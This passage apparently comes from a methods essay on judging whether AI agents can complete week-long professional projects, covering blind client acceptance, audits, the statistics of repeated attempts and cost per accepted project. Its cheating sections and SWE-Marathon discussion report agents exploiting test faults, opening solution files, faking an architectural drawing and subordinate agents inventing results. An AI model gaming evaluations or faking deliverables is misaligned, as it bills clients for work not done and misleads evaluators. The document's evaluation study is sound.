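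Clients who would never accept AI work should say so before the draw, and the report should state how many did. Their refusal may be reasonable, since someone who commissions a portrait, for example, may be paying partly for the painter's effort and attention, which blind judging leaves out. The blind acceptance rate shows whether the agent can do the work to a client's satisfaction, but it may overstate how much of that work the agent could sell openly.

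### How cheating corrupts the verdict

An agent can also get its work accepted without doing it. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating runs.

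| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| As success | over 270 hours | | over 87% |

The last column is only a rough illustration because its formula, *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*), assumes a typical slope. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest value is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three values robust. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so a few runs can change the estimate substantially.

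Leaving out the suspicious runs can inflate an agent's success rate, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they can't do honestly. If an agent completes three projects honestly, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure and 50% when the experimenters drop those four attempts. In METR's case, dropping such attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

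A trial should count cheating as failure, as METR normally does, because the client would be paying for work the agent hadn't done. This can underestimate the agent's ability, since an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut might have completed the project without it. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. The brief should therefore tell both agents and professionals which methods are forbidden, and the experimenters should close any loopholes they find in the pilot projects. Ordinary research must remain allowed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version of that benchmark permits legitimate internet use but gives zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution.

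An agent can deceive the judge of an open-ended project even when there is no test to exploit. For example, GPT-5.5 faked an architectural picture for a bathroom redesign in the Remote Labor Index. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work and discovered the problem when a builder asked for the dimensions.

Auditors should therefore read the agent's log even when the client is happy with the work. An audit can also clear an agent of suspicion. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had faked results to make the papers more attractive. They did find five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misreported results, but the main agent had caught all five before they reached the final draft.

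### A procedure for acceptance

The following procedure combines these judges and treats agents and professionals alike.

1. **Write down the requirements.** Before any work starts, the client lists what the delivery must contain and which faults would make it worthless. Clients often do this anyway. *UpBench* (2025) turned 322 paid jobs from Upwork into a benchmark by extracting requirements such as file types and formatting standards from the clients' posts. Those jobs were simple, however. In an open-ended project the client must be free to reject the work for a fault that isn't on the list, with a written reason.
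2. **Put money at stake.** The experimenters give the client the market price of the project. The client keeps the money after rejecting a delivery and pays it out after accepting one, and can't use rejected work.
3. **Mix the deliveries.** An agent and a professional both do the project. The client gets both results on the same day, in random order and without names or revealing file data, and decides on each as if it were the only one.
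4. **Allow one round of revision.** The first verdict determines the acceptance rate for unsupervised work. Each worker then gets the client's written comments and may revise once, and the client gives a second verdict, which the experimenters report separately. A random draw picks one of the client's verdicts to carry out. Since any verdict could be the one that costs money, the client has a reason to take them all seriously.
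5. **Get a second opinion.** An expert in the trade judges each first delivery without knowing the client's verdict. If they disagree, another expert reads both sets of reasons and decides. The report gives the acceptance rate before and after these decisions. If only one of the two rates supports the claim, the trial hasn't settled it.
6. **Audit the accepted work.** Independent auditors read the logs and working files for signs of cheating. Any delivery that depended on cheating becomes a failure.
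7. **Check again after six months.** An inspector who doesn't know who did the work tests all accepted deliveries, including those the client didn't keep. The client reports whether the delivery it did keep is still in use and what repairs it has needed.

The fourth step separates work accepted as delivered from work accepted only after a person revised it. Qi and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers merged most of the changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nearly half of the merged changes needed human revision first. Counting all the merges together would credit the agent with revisions that people made.

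## Repeated attempts and the number of projects needed

Suppose clients accept 60 of an agent's 100 deliveries. If the agent did 100 different projects, this is good evidence that it succeeds more often than not. If it did 20 projects five times each, it may have succeeded every time on 12 of them and failed every time on the other eight. That would be weak evidence, because a fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

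### Ten attempts at one project

An agent's results vary between attempts at the same project because models choose their words partly at random, and a small difference on the first day can lead to a very different product on the fifth. Results also vary between projects because some suit the agent better than others. Ten attempts at building one website therefore show how often the agent can build that website, but not whether it can build a different one for another client.

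Let σ² be the variance of the agent's chance of success from project to project, and *w* the average variance of single attempts at the same project. If the experimenters draw *n* projects at random and run *m* attempts at each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{w}{nm}$$

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. An agent like GPT-5 in METR's example always succeeds on a third of projects and never succeeds on another third. If we assume it succeeds half the time on the rest, then σ² = 1/6 and *w* = 1/12. The table shows the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

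| Design | Attempts in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One project, ten attempts | 10 | 42 points |
| Ten projects, one attempt each | 10 | 16 points |
| Ten projects, ten attempts each | 100 | 13 points |
| 100 projects, one attempt each | 100 | 5 points |

Ninety extra attempts at the same ten projects reduce the error by only three points, whereas ninety new projects reduce it by eleven.

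METR's data look much like this example. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's runs at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks can also resemble each other. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so Zhao treats each family as one unit when calculating the uncertainty. Five projects from the same client would need to be grouped in a similar way.

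Repeating a few projects is still useful, because it shows whether a failure was bad luck or would happen every time. Experimenters can report these repeats separately and calculate the acceptance rate from one attempt per project.

### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers who repeat attempts often report how likely the agent is to succeed in at least one of *k* attempts (pass@k) or in all *k* (pass^k). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

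$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (*k* = 3) and a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. The same agent can therefore look almost perfect or unreliable, depending on which figure is reported.

A client who gets a single delivery should care about the 80% success rate per attempt. The 99% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds matters only if something, such as a reliable test, can pick out the good version. In an open-ended project a person would have to choose, which counts as help. The 51% chance that all three attempts succeed is useful to a client who orders the same kind of work repeatedly and needs every delivery to succeed.

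The formulas also assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every project. When projects differ, success in all *k* attempts is more common than the formula predicts and success in at least one is less common, as Tran-Truong and Le (2026) show in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. An agent that succeeds every time on 80% of projects and fails every time on the rest scores 80% on both measures. The gap between the two measures therefore helps show how much of the failure comes from luck.

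Experimenters can estimate both measures for one project by counting groups of attempts. For *n* attempts with *c* successes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

There are ten ways to choose three attempts from five. If four of the five succeeded, all ten choices include a success, so pass@3 is 100%, but only four include no failure, so pass^3 is 40%. This method works only if nothing left behind by earlier attempts, such as an email to a supplier, affects later ones.

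*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran an agent ten times on each of 500 tasks, reports that many studies still give only the single-attempt rate, often from one run, and rarely say how many runs they did. A reliability tracker at Princeton shows a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, now reports both alongside the single-attempt rate in its programming benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Opus 5 has the highest single-attempt rate there, 62.1%, when the code only has to pass tests of its behaviour.

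### How many successes exclude a low rate

A high success rate in a small trial may be luck. To rule out a true rate of only *p*₀, experimenters calculate how often an agent with that rate would do at least as well as the one they tested. By convention, they reject *p*₀ if this would happen 5% of the time or less.

The calculation is easiest for an unbroken run of successes. An agent with a 50% success rate completes five projects in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, so five straight successes exclude a true rate of 50% or less. Four don't, since 0.5⁴ is 6.3%. If the agent also fails sometimes, the experimenters have to add up the probabilities of all results at least as good as theirs. For *c* successes in *n* projects, they need

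$$\sum_{i=c}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

| True rate to exclude | Unbroken run needed | Successes needed in 40 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 5 | 26 |
| 80% or less | 14 | 37 |
| 90% or less | 29 | 40 |

These numbers hold if the experimenters draw the projects at random, give the agent one attempt at each and fix the number of projects in advance. They then need no separate correction for differences between projects. But the five successes in a row have to be the whole trial. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 47% chance of succeeding five times in a row at some point in 40 projects, and a developer could publish only those five.

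A good agent can also fall short of these thresholds. One with a true success rate of 80% completes five projects in a row only a third of the time. With 40 projects, an agent whose true rate is 70% has an 81% chance of reaching 26 successes, which is reasonable for a trial. Showing a rate above 80% takes 37 successes, which an agent with a true rate of 90% reaches only 42% of the time. Even at 95%, an agent falls short in about one trial in seven. A failed trial of this size would be weak evidence about whether the agent's true rate is above 80%.

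### Matching professionals who also fail

Professionals don't succeed every time either, even at short tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists human success rates of 78% on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and 72% on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks.

Finding no statistically significant difference between agents and professionals doesn't show that agents match professionals, because small trials rarely find one. If professionals complete nine of ten projects and the agent completes six, the difference is not significant (*p* = 0.30), but it is too large to call the results a match. To show that a cheaper drug is about as good as an established one, medical researchers set a margin, the largest shortfall they would tolerate, and test whether they can rule out anything worse.

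Let *d* be the margin. The agent passes if the one-sided lower 95% confidence limit for its success rate minus the professionals' rate is above −*d*. If both groups complete 32 of 40 projects, the measured difference is zero and its standard error is about nine points, so the lower limit is about −15 points (−1.645 × 9). This result can support the claim that agents are less than about 15 points worse than professionals, but not that they are less than ten points worse. If the agent completes 30 projects instead, the limit drops to about −20 points.

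For two groups that do separate projects and have true rates *p*_A and *p*_H that are equal, the number of projects each group needs for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_H(1-p_H)\big]}{d^2}$$

Giving both workers the same projects usually reduces the number of projects needed, since some projects are hard for everyone. The number then depends on how often only one of the two succeeds. The last column of the table assumes that this happens on 20% of projects. All figures assume true success rates of 80%.

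| Margin | Separate projects, per group | The same projects for both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 31 |
| 15 points | 88 | 55 |
| 10 points | 198 | 124 |

The margin should be based on how many extra failures per hundred projects clients would accept in exchange for a faster or cheaper service. It also has to be small compared with the professionals' success rate. If professionals satisfied only 30% of clients, a margin of 20 points would allow an agent to pass by satisfying barely more than 10%.

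### Choosing a threshold

A 50% threshold fits the claim that agents complete week-long projects more often than not, and 40 projects are enough to test that claim. Meeting the threshold does not show whether an agent is worth hiring, because half its work could be unusable.

People often call an agent dependable if it succeeds 80% of the time, but this threshold is only a convention. It is too low for work on which professionals succeed 95% of the time, since the agent would fail four times as often, and too high if clients accept only 60% of the professionals' work. To claim that an agent could replace a professional, experimenters need to compare its success rate with the human rate, using a set margin, even though this makes the trial larger and more expensive. Without human results, they can still report that the agent's success rate is above 80%, as long as they don't claim that it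 matches human performance.

Some buyers need a success rate far above 80%. Ruling out a rate of 99% or less would take 299 straight successes, which is impractical for week-long projects. Even on METR's much shorter tasks, Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure time horizons at 95% success with confidence.

### What repeated runs on long tasks have found

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, which is at least a working week. The tasks include rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language, and building a working copy of Slack. Each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, with time limits of two to ten hours. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

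In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as opening a file with the solution. In 10.2%, it delivered work that depended on an obvious trick, although none of the 132 tricks the team identified earned a pass. GPT-5.5 delivered such work in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the audit could detect only cheating that left traces.

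Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs per task are too few to detect small differences between agents. But five runs per task can't make up for having only 20 tasks. The error bars in their charts treat each run as independent, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points for a 30% success rate from 100 runs. If all five runs at a task ended the same way, the standard error for tasks of this kind in general would be 10 points. The right value is probably between the two. Either way, a rate below 30% is clearly below half. These tasks are less open-ended than a typical client's project, since hidden tests decide whether the agent succeeded on most of them.

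Repeated runs also show how misleading the best attempt can be. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, such as making a program faster or training a better model, with three runs per model on each task. The 756 runs had budgets of two to twelve hours and, together with follow-up experiments, cost about $100,000 in model use. A program scored the results from 0 to 1. The best model led the worst by 0.237 on the average of the three runs, but by 0.122 on the best of the three.

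The weaker models could often produce good work, then, but less reliably. Kimi K2.7 Code was only 0.028 behind GLM-5.2 on best runs but much further behind on average. Giving Kimi its developer's own scaffold raised its average by 0.055 but hardly changed its best results. A test that reports only the best run would therefore miss much of the benefit a client gets from a better scaffold. Li and colleagues don't say how long the tasks would take people, so their scores can't be read as success rates on week-long projects.

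Success rates on more recent benchmarks are still below one half. In October 2026, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks with a 90-minute limit. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 13 tasks (28.3%) when a pass required 95% of the available credit and nine (19.6%) when it required full credit. The 95% confidence interval for 13 successes in 46 tasks runs from about 17% to 43%. Across all models, 50 runs passed and 90 came close, so many runs produced work with a few faults that somebody would still have to find and repair.

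Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has the highest scores of these benchmarks. On its 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, and the next five models score between 41% and 43.4%. The standard error of each score is about 4.5 points, so the order of the top six could easily change with another set of tasks.

### Whole projects and the sum of their stages

Testing short stages separately and multiplying their success rates is less expensive than running week-long attempts, but Peng and colleagues explain why it can fail. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of four independent repairs should complete all four 41% of the time, so a 41% success rate would not suggest that long work is itself a problem. But if the agent completed all four only 10% of the time, something about doing the repairs in sequence would have to be making them harder.

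They measure this with the "horizon residual", the natural logarithm of the expected success rate divided by the observed one:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}} = \ln\frac{0.41}{0.10} \approx 1.41$$

A residual of zero means the agent's results on the stages correctly predict its result on the whole task, and a positive one means it does worse on the whole task than they predict. The residual doesn't show whether the agent lost track of the goal, for example, or made an early mistake that spoiled files it needed later. Measuring it takes many full attempts. With 20 tries at each stage and 20 at the whole task, the approximate formula from Peng and colleagues would give a 95% interval of 0.02 to 2.8 in this example.

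The 10% is invented, but real comparisons point the same way. In ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of software bugs when each one started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix when starting from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a software project, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. Nobody has multiplied the stage scores together to predict a score for the whole project, so some of this drop could be the ordinary accumulation of errors.

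The comparisons support judging agents on whole projects. Testing each stage separately gives the agent a correct starting point every time, as a perfect reviewer does in the five-stage example.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for estimating success at longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This could happen if a task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any of them ends the attempt. The chance of success at a task of length *t* is then

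$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the agent's half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of 20-hour projects should complete 64% of 40-hour ones.

Ord had called the evidence only suggestive, but he changed his mind in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a value below 1 means it falls. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the value for every model was below 1, mostly around 0.6, while the value for humans was about 0.37. The table shows what each curve predicts for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

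| Human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The data can't show which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that a constant-rate curve and METR's curve produced almost identical rankings of models on a set of mathematical programming problems. Ord notes that METR's curve fits its tasks slightly better than the Weibull curve, but that the two curves' estimates of the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

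A falling failure rate can also come from a mix of easier and harder tasks, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half 64 hours. Average success drops by 55% over the first 16 hours, to 45%, but by only 21% of that remainder over the next 16. The failure rate within each task is constant, but the overall rate seems to fall because the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly of the easier kind. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's with a slope of 1 or less can always arise from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates.

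Repeated runs provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that four runs all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task four times as long, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in four runs should then be a quarter of the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. This suggests that agents' failure rates rise during a task, or that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time they take humans.

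Zhao's own estimates are in the same direction for the five strongest models in METR's older data, even when he compares only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, the result disappears for all ten leading models when he uses only tasks that METR timed people doing.

Results from longer tasks also fit a rising failure rate better than a constant one. ChainSWE's agents did worse when they had to build on their own changes. In *SWE-Marathon*, runs with longer streaks of identical commands passed less often in three of the five main scaffolds, and with Claude Code the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2%. But agents may repeat themselves because they are already failing. The overall pass rate of under 30% can't test the model, because it averages over tasks of 40 to 400 hours and any of the three curves could produce it. The 36-task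 study can't test it either, because its scores measure quality instead of survival. Its large differences between runs do fit Ord's idea that chance mistakes matter.

The constant-rate model is therefore useful for rough estimates near an agent's measured horizon. In the example above, the choice of curve alone moves the prediction for a 40-hour project from 18% to 30%, and only attempts at projects of that length can show which figure is more accurate.

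## Comparing the cost with that of human workers

An agent that attempts a project for $100 looks much cheaper than a professional who charges $600. But if clients accept only one delivery in ten, each accepted project costs $1,000, and that is before anyone pays to have the work checked. A fair comparison uses the cost per accepted project:

$$\text{cost per accepted project} = \frac{M + P + R}{a}$$

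*M* is the average model and computing cost per attempt, *P* is the cost of preparing the attempt, *R* is the cost of reviewing the delivery, and *a* is the acceptance rate. Dividing by *a* spreads the cost of failed attempts over the successful ones.

A client can use this figure to decide whether to try the agent first and hire a professional if it fails. If an attempt costs *c* in total and the professional costs *H*, the expected bill is *c* + (1 − *a*)*H*. Trying the agent first therefore saves money on average exactly when *c*/*a*, its cost per accepted project, is less than *H*. This assumes that the client can accept the delay and that the professional always succeeds.

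The figure is an average, so a client can pay for twenty attempts and still have no completed project if the agent always fails at that kind of work.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

Suppose an agent uses $100 of model time per attempt and clients accept 25% of its deliveries. Clients spend half an hour preparing each attempt and an hour reviewing the result, at $60 an hour. The scaffold cost $4,000 to build and serves 100 attempts.

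| Costs counted | Per attempt | Per accepted project |
|---|---|---|
| Model time, successful attempts only | $100 | $100 |
| Model time, all attempts | $100 | $400 |
| Plus preparation | $130 | $520 |
| Plus review | $190 | $760 |
| Plus a share of the scaffold | $230 | $920 |

A developer could truthfully announce that its agent completed projects for $100 each, although they cost $920.

Many comparisons give only the price of an attempt. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people charged $24.79 per task on average, while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, a saving of 90.4%. At those prices, the agent would break even if only about 10% of its deliveries were accepted. But the paper also says that people may still have to verify the agents' work, and a $5 check of each delivery would raise the break-even rate to about 30%.

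The Remote Labor Index has a measure called autoflation, which also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For each project, Mazeika and colleagues take the lower of the professional's price and the cost of the cheapest successful agent, then calculate how far the total bill falls. Suppose professionals charge $600 for each of 100 projects, and an agent succeeds on 16 of them at $150 per attempt. Autoflation is then 12%, which is what a client would save by knowing in advance which projects the agent can do. A client who tried the agent on all 100 projects and then hired professionals for the 84 it failed would pay 9% more than if professionals had done them all.

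*AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing training tasks for AI models, includes the cost of rejected work in its cost per usable task. That cost ranged from $4.81 to $27.69, depending on the agent. Two agents with almost the same score, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, differed in cost by a factor of 2.3. Even calculating the spending on the model can require judgment. For one agent, prompt caching, which lowers the price of text the model has already read, never switched on, so the paper replaced the actual bill of $746.55 with an estimate of $168.20. The estimate is reasonable for comparing models, but whoever ran the agent still paid the larger amount.

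The scaffold's share of the cost depends on how many attempts use it. Spread over 100 attempts, the $4,000 scaffold adds $160 to the cost of each accepted project, but over 10,000 attempts it adds $1.60. Experimenters should therefore report the building cost separately and say how many attempts they divided it by.

Checking an agent's work can cost more than producing it. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to reproduce published AI research. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, experts typically needed dozens of hours to evaluate one attempt, which cost thousands of dollars. If a review costs $3,000 and one attempt in five succeeds, reviews alone cost $15,000 per accepted project. An AI judge evaluated an attempt for $66 and matched human judgment 83% of the time, but it used detailed criteria that the papers' original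 authors had helped write. An open-ended project has no such criteria, and a client who relies on a judge that is wrong one time in six will pay for some bad work.

Agents also differ in how much checking they need. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents for professional work, cites a study in which agents of similar accuracy could require different amounts of human assessment before they were reliable enough to use. Another survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), notes that a cheaper setup can cost more overall if its work needs more repair. For example, saving $20 on the model adds $10 to the total cost if someone paid $60 an hour then spends an extra half-hour fixing the result.

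### Counting the human side the same way

The same formula applies to human workers, with their pay in place of the model's bill, because they also need briefs, their work needs checking, and some of it isn't good enough. A client who pays only for accepted work doesn't bear the whole cost of a freelancer's failures, but freelancers have to recover the rest through their prices.

The result depends heavily on which workers the agent is compared with. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on companies' real tasks, estimates the cost of US work by multiplying the hours needed by the hourly wage, then by 1.3 to cover benefits such as health insurance and paid leave. By this method, an employee on $50 an hour costs $2,600 for a 40-hour project. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index reported a mean price of $632.60 and a mean time of 28.9 hours per project, or about $22 an hour. At that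 rate, 40 hours cost about $880. An agent that costs $1,500 per accepted project would be cheaper than the employee but much more expensive than the freelancer, so anyone claiming cost parity has to specify which workers they mean.

### Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects in the index. The Center for AI Safety had capped the model's spending at $150 per project, so the average spending per successful project, including failed attempts, was at most about $949 (150 / 0.158). The other two agents tested at the time had the default cap of $50.

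| Agent | Cap per project | Acceptance rate | Maximum model spending per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 |

Fable 5's $949 is 50% more than the mean human price of $632.60, but this doesn't show that the agent cost more than the freelancers. The $949 is based on the spending cap, which the Center set so that most projects would finish below it. At the index's launch, the average attempt cost $2.34 and none cost more than $30. Fable 5 certainly cost more than those early agents, but if it averaged less than $100 per project, its model spending per accepted project was below the mean human price.

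The agent compares less well with human workers if the projects it completed were cheaper than average, as completed projects were when the index launched. Mazeika and colleagues report that the six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or $287 on average. If Fable 5's 38 successes had the same average price, it would break even at about $45 per attempt. Its successes were probably worth an average of more than $287, because the newer agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones, and long projects tend to have higher prices. But the median price in the index is only $200, so a few expensive projects account for much of the mean.

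The cost of review isn't included either. Each project needed two or three evaluations, which took 11.4 minutes each on average. At $50 an hour, that adds roughly $120 to $180 per accepted project. A client would probably need longer, because the evaluators had a professional's finished version for comparison and could stop at the first fatal flaw. The human prices are also self-reported and aren't adjusted for inflation.

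The published figures therefore don't show whether Fable 5 was cheaper than the freelancers. The Center could narrow the range considerably by publishing the agent's average spending and the prices of the 38 projects it completed.

### A $1,000 app and $23,000 a day

The App Store experiment cost about $991, of which building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The rest went on checking for Apple's decision, whereas a person would have waited for the email. Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the scaffold could have cut the bill by a factor of ten. Partway through the wait, the agent reduced its running cost on its own from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to subordinate agents and keeping shorter notes. At the original rate, ten days would have cost $8,400.

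The first app cost about $1,560 after adding eight hours of human setup, at $65 an hour including benefits, and another $50 of model use. A second app could reuse the setup, and with a cheaper way of waiting it might cost around $100. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether it covers the first app or the next one.

A much larger figure comes from OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, writes that AI researchers are using "up to $23,000 a day" of coding agents. In its own report, OpenAI gives this as the 90th percentile of daily use per researcher in October, so one researcher in ten used at least that much. The median was $2,400. Both amounts are at the list prices outside customers pay, and running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less.

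Neither amount is the cost of a project, because most of OpenAI's researchers run several agents at once. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, more than two-thirds had at least four working simultaneously by mid-October, and over a tenth had at least 16. If a researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day and complete one week-long project in five days, they cost $12,000 per project. If they complete ten in that time, they cost $1,200 per project. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of projects, and the cost of the researchers' time supervising the agents would have to be added too.

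### Does an agent have to be as cheap as a person?

Some people would say that price has nothing to do with ability. A chess program that beats the world champion can play better than the champion, even if it runs on a million-dollar computer. Requiring agents to cost no more than human workers would also miss the early warnings that Kapoor and colleagues want from expensive experiments. Price also matters little to some users. A company racing to build a better AI model, or a government with an urgent military problem, might pay ten times a professional's fee to have the work done tonight.

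With unlimited spending, even an agent that fails 95% of the time can succeed through repeated attempts. Requiring the agent to cost no more than a human worker would rule out most such results. If an agent costs $50,000 to build a website that a freelancer would build for $900, hardly any client will use the agent, so the result changes little in practice.

The objection about repetition is a good reason to limit what counts as an attempt, but not to require cost parity with human workers. If someone else picks the best of a hundred versions for the agent, that already counts as help. But like a designer who discards ninety-nine sketches before delivering a logo, an agent that makes a hundred versions, recognises the good one and delivers only that has done the project, though at a high price.

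Requiring parity would also make ability depend on local wages. The agent that costs $1,500 per project would count as able to do the work when compared with the $2,600 employee but not when compared with the $880 freelancer, even though it delivers the same thing. Parity should be required for claims that agents can complete week-long projects unsupervised economically, or that they are about to replace the people who do the work now, but not for the claim that they can complete the projects at all. Experimenters should report the cost in either case.

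An agent that costs less per accepted project isn't always the better choice. *UpBench* compares agents, people and mixed teams by expected net value, which is the chance of success times the value of the finished work, minus the cost. Suppose a client has time for only one attempt and can choose an agent that costs $50 and succeeds 16% of the time or a professional who costs $630 and succeeds 90% of the time. The agent's cost per accepted project is less than half the professional's. For work worth $500, the agent is the better choice, with an expected net value of $30 compared with -$180 for the professional. For work worth $5,000, the professional is better, with an expected net value of $3,870 compared with $750 for the agent.

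### Success at several fixed budgets

Experimenters could give both sides of the dispute what they need by reporting the acceptance rate at several budgets fixed in the registered plan. In the following invented results, review costs $40 per attempt.

| Budget per attempt, all spent | Acceptance rate | Cost per accepted project | Cost of each additional accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | $900 | |
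| $200 | 30% | $800 | $750 |
| $800 | 45% | $1,867 | $4,000 |
| $3,200 | 50% | $6,480 | $48,000 |

Someone who wants to know the most the agent can do will look at the last row, while a client whose alternative is a $1,500 freelancer will choose the $200 budget. The last column shows that raising the budget from $800 to $3,200 produces only one more success in every twenty projects, at $48,000 per additional success. One of the budgets should equal the professional's price, so that readers can compare what the agent and the professional deliver for the same money.

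The cheapest way to collect these results is to run each project once with the largest budget and save the unfinished work when spending reaches each smaller limit. But an agent that knows it has $3,200 may spend the first $50 on reading, when it would have planned differently with only $50. Running a separate attempt at each budget avoids this problem but costs more. Experimenters who can't afford four attempts at every project can randomly assign each project to one budget, which gives a fair comparison but leaves fewer projects at each budget. Experimenters should also report how much the agent spent, since agents sometimes stop with money left.

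### How quickly a verdict on cost goes out of date

Cost comparisons based on the Remote Labor Index can become outdated within months. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the leaderboard with 41.3%. If the cap was still $150, model spending per accepted project was at most $363, well below the mean human price that Fable 5's limit had exceeded four months earlier. The Dutch article mentions a budget for each project but not its size, and a cap of $450 would bring the limit back up to about $1,090.

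The price of using the models is also falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets the price of Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than for Fable 5.1. A faster mode costs twice as much, so an attempt that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs $120 at the standard price and $240 in fast mode. Experimenters should therefore publish the number of tokens read and written, the date and the prices they paid, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

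A cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of review. If that $120 attempt also needs $30 of review and clients accept 30% of the work, an accepted project costs $500. Halving the model's price reduces this to $300, and even a free model would leave $100. Lower prices don't guarantee lower bills either, because people may use more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using a little over $600 worth a day. The October median was about four times as high.

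The next model or price cut may overturn a finding that an agent costs too much, but a finding that it can do the work at some price should hold for much longer, provided that the model remains available.

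## Published week-long runs judged by these criteria

The best-known evidence that agents can do a week or more of human work comes from five projects published in 2026. Agents built a web browser and a C compiler, converted a large program from one programming language to another, wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and rebuilt existing programs for a benchmark. Most of these projects were experiments to find out how far agents could get, which didn't require registering a plan in advance or hiring professionals for comparison. Without those steps, though, others can conclude less from the results.

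### Cursor's web browser

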